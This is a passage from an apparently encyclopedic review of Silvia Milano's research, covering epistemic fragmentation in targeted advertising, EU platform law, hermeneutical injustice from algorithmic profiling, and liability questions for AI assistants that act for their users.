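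Milano and colleagues answer that these problems affect all recommender systems and that large platforms need such systems. They call for auditing, continuous monitoring of the preferences that systems infer, and explanations that help people use recommendations actively. This is a good defence against anyone who prefers a user-centred design, but it is less convincing against someone who thinks satisfying preferences is the wrong goal. Relying on explanations also gives users some of the work that the survey had warned against giving them.

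Fabbri builds on the four-group model but doubts that companies have much incentive to make their systems transparent. He also worries that steering people towards what is good for society could be paternalistic. He proposes that the system ask users what they want before it recommends anything. Companies would have a realistic incentive to do this because they would learn users' explicit preferences, but this would give them more personal data, which the survey treated as a source of risk.

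Burke and colleagues cite both papers and use a finer classification. They separate songwriters, who earn royalties when a system recommends a singer's recording, from the singers. They also include people affected by a user's choices, such as children whose teacher picks books from a list of recommendations, and outside parties such as anti-discrimination agencies. This improves on "society", which covers too many different people to be much use in measurement. They also note that typical datasets pose a practical obstacle because they contain little or no information about anyone except the users.

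### Adverts that nobody else can see

The paper on advertising starts from how regulators find out about harmful adverts. Milano, Mittelstadt and Wachter give an example in a 2021 article for the general public, *It’s not just political ads that are made to divide us*, published by The Next Web. In 2015, Protein World ran posters on the London Underground showing a model in a bikini with the question "Are you beach body ready?" Many commuters complained that the advert promoted harmful stereotypes. A ban and a public inquiry into socially responsible advertising followed.

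Only 378 people complained, although hundreds of thousands had probably seen the posters. Online, the company could have shown the advert only to people likely to welcome its message, and perhaps nobody would have complained. Angry commuters also defaced some of the posters, which may have led others to question the message, and people who saw the advert online would have missed this.

In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues call the underlying problem epistemic fragmentation. They define a personal context as the facts about a person together with the content that person sees. Fragmentation occurs when people cannot access one another's personal contexts. This differs from a filter bubble, in which someone sees too narrow a range of information. Showing people a wider variety of adverts would not solve fragmentation,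 because they could still have no idea what their neighbours see.

It matters most for what the authors call contextual harms, which depend on who sees an advert as well as its content. An advert for fatty food may be acceptable when adults see it and exploitative when a company aims it at children. Not seeing adverts can also harm people, as when a job seeker gets no job adverts.

Reports of such harms have often come from third parties. A financial adviser may recognise a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher may see that a fashion advert exploits teenagers' insecurities. They are unlikely to be fooled themselves, but they know people who might be. If the advert is targeted online, they may never see it.

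One of regulators' two main responses has been to make consumers more aware, for example by telling them why they are seeing an advert and letting them change their settings. Milano and colleagues object that people who agree with a sexist stereotype are unlikely to report it, however well they understand the targeting. An explanation of the adverts someone sees also cannot reveal the job adverts they are not shown. Constant vigilance would remove much of the convenience that targeting is supposed to offer.

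The other response is for regulators and platforms to monitor adverts themselves. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, for instance, has used online profiles that pose as children to check which adverts they receive. This recovers some of the missing context, but only for groups the regulator has already thought to check. Detecting exclusion more generally would require a large, representative record of adverts and their audiences, which raises privacy problems. Milano and her co-authors also worry about letting platforms and regulators decide what counts as harmful, because public views on this change and regulators learn about those changes partly through complaints.

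They propose a "civic model", in which people can see parts of one another's personal contexts and observe what the monitoring body does. An independent regulator would still write the rules and enforce them. The authors describe four ways to move towards this model:

- **Noisy targeting:** companies could target only broad groups, or would have to include some people outside the intended group. The authors admit that this does more for privacy than for fragmentation.
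- **Quotas:** regulators could limit the share of targeted adverts that each person sees, or the share of an advert's displays that a company may target.
- **A ban on targeting:** this would be the most direct option, but people might still see different adverts if the pages around them were personalised.
- **A new public forum:** technology could let people compare what they see. The news organisation The Markup, for example, planned to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded their adverts.

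The Protein World figures suggest a difficulty for quotas. If 400,000 people saw the posters, about one in a thousand complained. At that rate, an online advert that quotas showed to 5,000 people outside its target group would produce about five complaints. The real number could be lower, because these people would each see the advert alone, without the shared place to react that a crowded station provides.

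A new forum could do that, but only by revealing something about what other people see. Facebook moved against The Markup's project on privacy grounds. Milano and her co-authors also suggest publishing statistics on how adverts are distributed across groups. This seems a safer way to expose exclusion, although it would do less to help people understand one another's experience.

Milano has since extended the idea beyond advertising in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, written with Prunkl. Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *Beyond Distributive Justice* for the point that personalisation can isolate people in similar situations. They model adverts as distributing the concepts people need to make sense of their lives. Some people may never encounter a useful concept, while others may repeatedly see a distorted version of it.

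In their simulations, a system that pursued only economic returns showed too few adverts to the disadvantaged group. When missing an advert mattered a great deal, fairness constraints reduced the resulting harm at a modest cost. Without those constraints, a system that strongly emphasised avoiding the harm could concentrate adverts heavily on the disadvantaged group. This remedy differs in kind from the civic model because designers choose the groups and the weights in advance. It could reduce exclusion without anyone learning what other people see.

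### What EU law provides

Milano and colleagues thought the European Commission's proposal for a Digital Services Act, now the EU's main law on online platforms, was consistent with the civic model because it included public archives of adverts. The final law also requires these archives, so anyone can look up adverts that were not aimed at them. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), the archives must state whether an advertiser targeted particular groups, which main criteria it used and how many people saw the advert.

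This supplies part of what the civic model needs. Journalists have already used Facebook's archive to hold advertisers to account, and can play the role that the teacher and the financial adviser play offline. But people have to search an archive for an advert, whereas commuters come across a poster by chance. The archives also describe one advert at a time, so they do not show everything that a particular kind of person sees or misses. When a platform removes an advert because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the archive must leave out its content and who paid for it, so the public cannot examine some of the most harmful examples.

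Other parts of the Act come closer to a partial ban on targeting. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the first audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram under the law, lists a ban on adverts that use profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. Platforms also may not use profiling to target adverts at people they are reasonably certain are minors. Large platforms must also offer a version of their recommendations without profiling, which could reduce the differences between the pages on which adverts appear, but only for people who choose it.

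The EU's separate regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, goes further for the adverts it covers. It requires labels and notices that identify the sponsor and explain any targeting, and it allows online targeting with personal data only if people have given explicit consent for that purpose. These rules make political adverts easier to scrutinise, but most online advertising is commercial, and the rules would not cover an advert like Protein World's.

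## Work at Exeter and Munich on profiling, language models and AI assistants

The civic model of advertising relies on people recognising harmful adverts. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl examine harms that people fail to recognise, either because nobody has a concept for them yet or because the victims do not realise that a familiar concept applies.

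### Carmita Wood's missing word

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical" (interpretive) injustice for the wrong done to people who lack the shared concepts needed to understand their own experience or explain it to others. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked in the physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s.

Clanchy (2023) retells the story in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*. A professor repeatedly touched Wood and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment insurance, an investigator asked why she had left. She could only say that her reasons were personal, and he denied her claim. Wood later told her story to a women's group around Lin Farley, a colleague at Cornell. Several of Farley's students had had similar experiences. The group decided to hold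 a public meeting, needed a name for its subject, and came up with "sexual harassment".

On Fricker's account, as Clanchy sets it out, a person suffers a hermeneutical injustice when she has an interest in making something about herself understood, but a gap in the shared stock of concepts prevents this, and the gap exists because a group she belongs to is hermeneutically marginalised. Members of such a group have too little part in the work that produces and spreads concepts, such as journalism, politics, academia and law. In Wood's case the group is women. Men dominated those professions, and a name for what the professor did would not have served their interests.

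### How profiling isolates people

Milano and Prunkl focus on how the gap closed. Wood came to understand what had happened to her by comparing experiences with other women, which Farley had given them a place to do. Milano and Prunkl call such places epistemic infrastructure, a term that also covers schools, libraries and social networks. They argue that algorithmic profiling, the automated inference of facts about a person from personal data, damages this infrastructure.

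Profiling determines which posts, search results and adverts each person sees online. People may not know they are being profiled, and those who do often cannot see or understand their profiles. The result is the epistemic fragmentation that Milano and colleagues had described in their paper on advertising. Milano and Prunkl argue that this fragmentation makes it harder for people to form new concepts, get others to take them up, and apply them to their own lives.

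New concepts may fail to form because profiling systems often group people by patterns that match no familiar social category. If a system treats such a group badly, its members have no reason to look for one another, so nobody notices and names the pattern.

The main example of a failure of uptake is content moderation. Platforms check posts and adverts against rigid categories, largely by machine and without context. The people who suffer most from harmful content may have worked out better categories but have no way to add them to the system.

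A concept can be hard to apply even when everyone has it. A woman may know what sex discrimination is without realising that it is why she got no interview. She may accept the employer's explanation that she lacked a certain qualification, although statistics on all the applicants would show that requiring it unfairly disadvantages women. Milano and Prunkl describe this as a form of gaslighting.

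### How much the examples support

Two of the paper's examples come from published research, and in both, researchers rather than the people affected discovered the problem. In one, an American healthcare algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because it used past healthcare spending as a measure of need. In the other, setting one's gender to female in Google's advertising settings led to fewer adverts for high-paying jobs.

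This is good evidence that individuals miss patterns visible in larger datasets. But the concept of discrimination already existed, so neither case shows that fragmentation stops new concepts from forming. That claim is hard to test because, as Milano and Prunkl acknowledge, a missing concept often becomes apparent only once somebody has supplied it.

Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that warnings about epistemic injustice in health AI need evidence that the injustice is present and that it makes a system's effects undesirable. Milano and Prunkl would struggle to meet that standard because they describe a plausible mechanism but do not measure how often it operates.

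Another of their examples does not fit the mechanism very well. Many girls know that pictures on Instagram are posed and filtered, and schools discuss the problem, yet the pictures still make them feel worse about themselves. Isolation explains little of this, since the girls do talk about what they see. Milano and Prunkl themselves trace the problem to deeply rooted sexist norms.

They also concede that the internet has made it easier than ever for members of marginalised groups to find one another. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit forum for bisexual people, whose members developed their own terms, jokes and memes. Chen and colleagues also interviewed ten LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan about social media. Helpful ideas existed, but algorithms could hide them, and people sometimes lacked the confidence to explain their experiences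 to others. In this small sample, taking up and applying ideas was a bigger problem than forming them.

### Whether a social group has to be marginalised

Suppose an algorithm finds that people who browse late at night after losing a bet are likely to accept expensive loans, and shows them adverts for such loans. The group includes rich and poor people, men and women, and none of them knows that the group exists. They lack a concept that would help them understand what is happening. But no social group's marginalisation explains why they lack it, so on Fricker's account they seem to have been harmed without suffering a hermeneutical injustice.

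Milano and Prunkl answer that fragmentation does most damage to groups that already suffer injustice, because these groups are the most exposed to algorithmic discrimination. They call the result "infrastructurally produced" hermeneutical injustice. Their answer is reasonable for women who see worse job adverts. However, Fricker requires marginalisation to explain why the concept is missing, and Milano and Prunkl claim only that marginalised people suffer more from its absence. That unequal harm may raise questions of justice, but it does not show that marginalisation caused the absence.

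Clanchy, who was not writing about algorithms, drops Fricker's requirement that the victim belong to the marginalised group. A man sexually harassed by his boss in the early 1970s would have lacked a word for it for the same reason as Wood, because women had too little say in making concepts. He seems to suffer the same injustice although he is not a woman. But Clanchy's version still requires some group to be marginalised, so it does not cover the late-night gamblers' case.

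The paper's discussion of content moderation suggests a better answer. For Fricker, people are marginalised when they are excluded from the practices that produce concepts. If a platform's categories shape what people see, and users have no say in those categories, then users are marginalised in this respect, however powerful they are elsewhere.

Fricker already allows for "incidental" injustices, in which the victim is not generally powerless. In her example, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, the police dismiss a man's complaint about a stalker. Clanchy objects that the man, a journalist, is hardly excluded from making concepts. Platform users are a more convincing case, because they really are excluded. But including them makes nearly everyone online a potential victim, so the idea becomes less useful for picking out cases like Wood's.

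Mollema's *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (2025) classifies fragmentation, alongside marginalisation, as a background condition of hermeneutical injustice. The gamblers' case would then count as hermeneutical injustice, but only by extending Fricker's definition. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed's *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) credits Milano and Prunkl with looking beyond individuals to the relationships through which people pass on knowledge. Both papers summarise the argument sympathetically, but neither tests it.

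Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) raise a different difficulty in *Hidden Risks*, which discusses opaque AI systems in general. In one example, an AI hiring system rejects a well-qualified man for reasons that nobody can give him. They argue that people in his position do not necessarily lack concepts. More plausibly, they have received less information than they are due, which Fricker treats as a separate, distributive kind of epistemic injustice.

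Much of what Milano and Prunkl say about application seems open to this objection. The woman who got no interview already understands discrimination but needs the statistics. Milano and Prunkl allow that the gap at this stage need not be a missing concept, so the dispute is partly about labels, but it also affects the remedy. Publishing statistics can make up for a lack of information, while people need to meet and compare experiences to develop a missing concept.

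### Possible remedies

Milano and Prunkl suggest less personalised targeting, searchable archives of what different audiences see, and platforms designed so that users can share and compare their experiences. They think improving only one stage will not be enough, because a new concept does little good if moderators never adopt it.

Chen and colleagues used this scheme to design Queerbot, a chatbot that retrieves relevant material and helps LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan make sense of hostile posts and respond to them. Eight people joined design workshops and eleven tried the prototype. Participants found it helped them reinterpret hostile comments and explore their identities. These results are encouraging for uptake and application, although the test was small. A private conversation with a chatbot seems less likely to reveal a harm that nobody in the community has described yet.

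Giving people more concepts can also mislead them. Quaresmini and colleagues point to adverts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that use very broad lists of symptoms, so people who see them repeatedly may wrongly conclude that they have it. Milano and Prunkl concentrate on people who fail to apply a concept that fits, whereas these adverts can lead people to apply one that doesn't. Platforms would not prevent this mistake merely by spreading useful concepts more widely.

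### Public broadcasters and generative recommender systems

The BBC was a partner in the research for Milano's 2022 report on public service media. According to the University of Exeter's *New research identifies how public service media organisations can lead the way* (2022), Milano and her co-authors interviewed BBC engineering, product and editorial staff, as well as broadcasters in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and Sweden.

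The report makes nine recommendations. Broadcasters should work out what public service value means in the digital age, publish research on what audiences expect from personalisation, and involve the public in designing and evaluating their systems. The report also calls for a publicly funded research centre. It recommends balancing user control with convenience, which fits Milano's earlier doubts about leaving users to protect themselves.

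Milano said at the time that more personalisation could help public broadcasters reach new audiences. This is in some tension with the paper on profiling. A national broadcaster is one of the few places where millions of people see the same thing, and personalising its output gives up some of that shared context. The report's call to define public service value first is sensible because a broadcaster could then count shared viewing as part of that value.

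The 2024 review of generative recommender systems, led by the computer scientist Yashar Deldjoo, is mostly technical. It covers models that work with records of users' behaviour, with text, and with images and video, and discusses how to evaluate their harms. Milano and Atoosa Kasirzadeh are philosophers in a group of mainly computer scientists, so they probably contributed most to the discussion of harms, but the list of authors does not show who wrote which part. The same ten people presented a tutorial on the subject at a conference in 2025.

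Generative systems could make fragmentation worse. An ordinary recommender system chooses adverts from a catalogue, so two people can find out that they saw the same one. They could not do this if a system wrote a new advert for each person, and a public archive would have to store a huge number of versions to be useful.

### Language models in universities

In 2023, Milano, McGrane and Leonelli published *Large language models challenge the future of higher education*, a two-page piece in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, and universities were still deciding how to respond.

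Part of the difficulty concerns McGrane's field, educational measurement. An essay is evidence of what a student knows and can do, but it is much weaker evidence if a model could have written it. This problem has grown since 2023. Early chatbots' writing was often recognisable by its invented references and bland arguments, whereas the models of late 2026 can do much better than most students. Supervised exams avoid the problem, but they are a poor test of whether someone can carry out a long piece of research.

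### Assistants that act for their users

In 2024, Milano and Nyholm wrote a short piece for the same journal in response to a long Google DeepMind report on the ethics of advanced AI assistants. The report discusses systems that plan and carry out actions for a user, such as arranging a trip, and which kinds of assistant people should want. Milano and Nyholm think a more basic question is whether such assistants are feasible at all given ordinary ethical and legal requirements. They raise the problems of who is liable for what an assistant does and whether users can really transfer some of their power to act to a machine.

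Suppose an AI assistant books a non-refundable flight for the wrong week. A human travel agent who did this could apologise, explain the mistake and perhaps pay for it. The assistant can't pay, so the cost must fall on the user, the company that made the assistant or the airline. Each can plausibly say they didn't make the choice.

The more an assistant decides for its user, the less it resembles an automatic bank payment. Automatic payments bind people, yet nobody thinks that they have transferred their agency to the bank's software, which might suggest that an assistant needs no powers of its own either. But the customer chooses the amount and recipient of those payments in advance, while an assistant is useful because it makes choices that the user has not made.

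Companies now sell AI assistants that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so there is no longer much doubt that they are technically feasible. This does not refute Milano and Nyholm, who made a cautious claim about ethics and law. In 2024 their argument could count as a reason to hesitate before building such assistants. It is now more useful as a reason to decide who is responsible for the assistants' mistakes and to limit what assistants may do without asking.

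### Current research

According to the Technical University of Munich, Milano now studies how recommender systems and AI assistants affect knowledge, values and rational agency, the ability to decide and act for reasons. The university lists polarisation, autonomy and the governance of algorithms among her topics, along with her earlier subject of self-locating belief. The chapter "Recommended!" appeared in 2024 in *Living with AI*, a collection edited by David Edmonds.

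The university gives only the titles of three recent talks by Milano on these subjects, so they indicate her interests but not her conclusions. In March 2025 she gave a keynote, "Accuracy of Prediction and Freedom of Choice", at a philosophy of science congress in Erlangen. That July she spoke in Glasgow on "Recommender Systems and Epistemic Polarisation". In June 2026 she returned to the subject of education with "Borrowed Wisdom: AI-assisted learning and the temptation of easy knowledge", a keynote at a symposium in Lugano on the ethics of generative AI in education and research.
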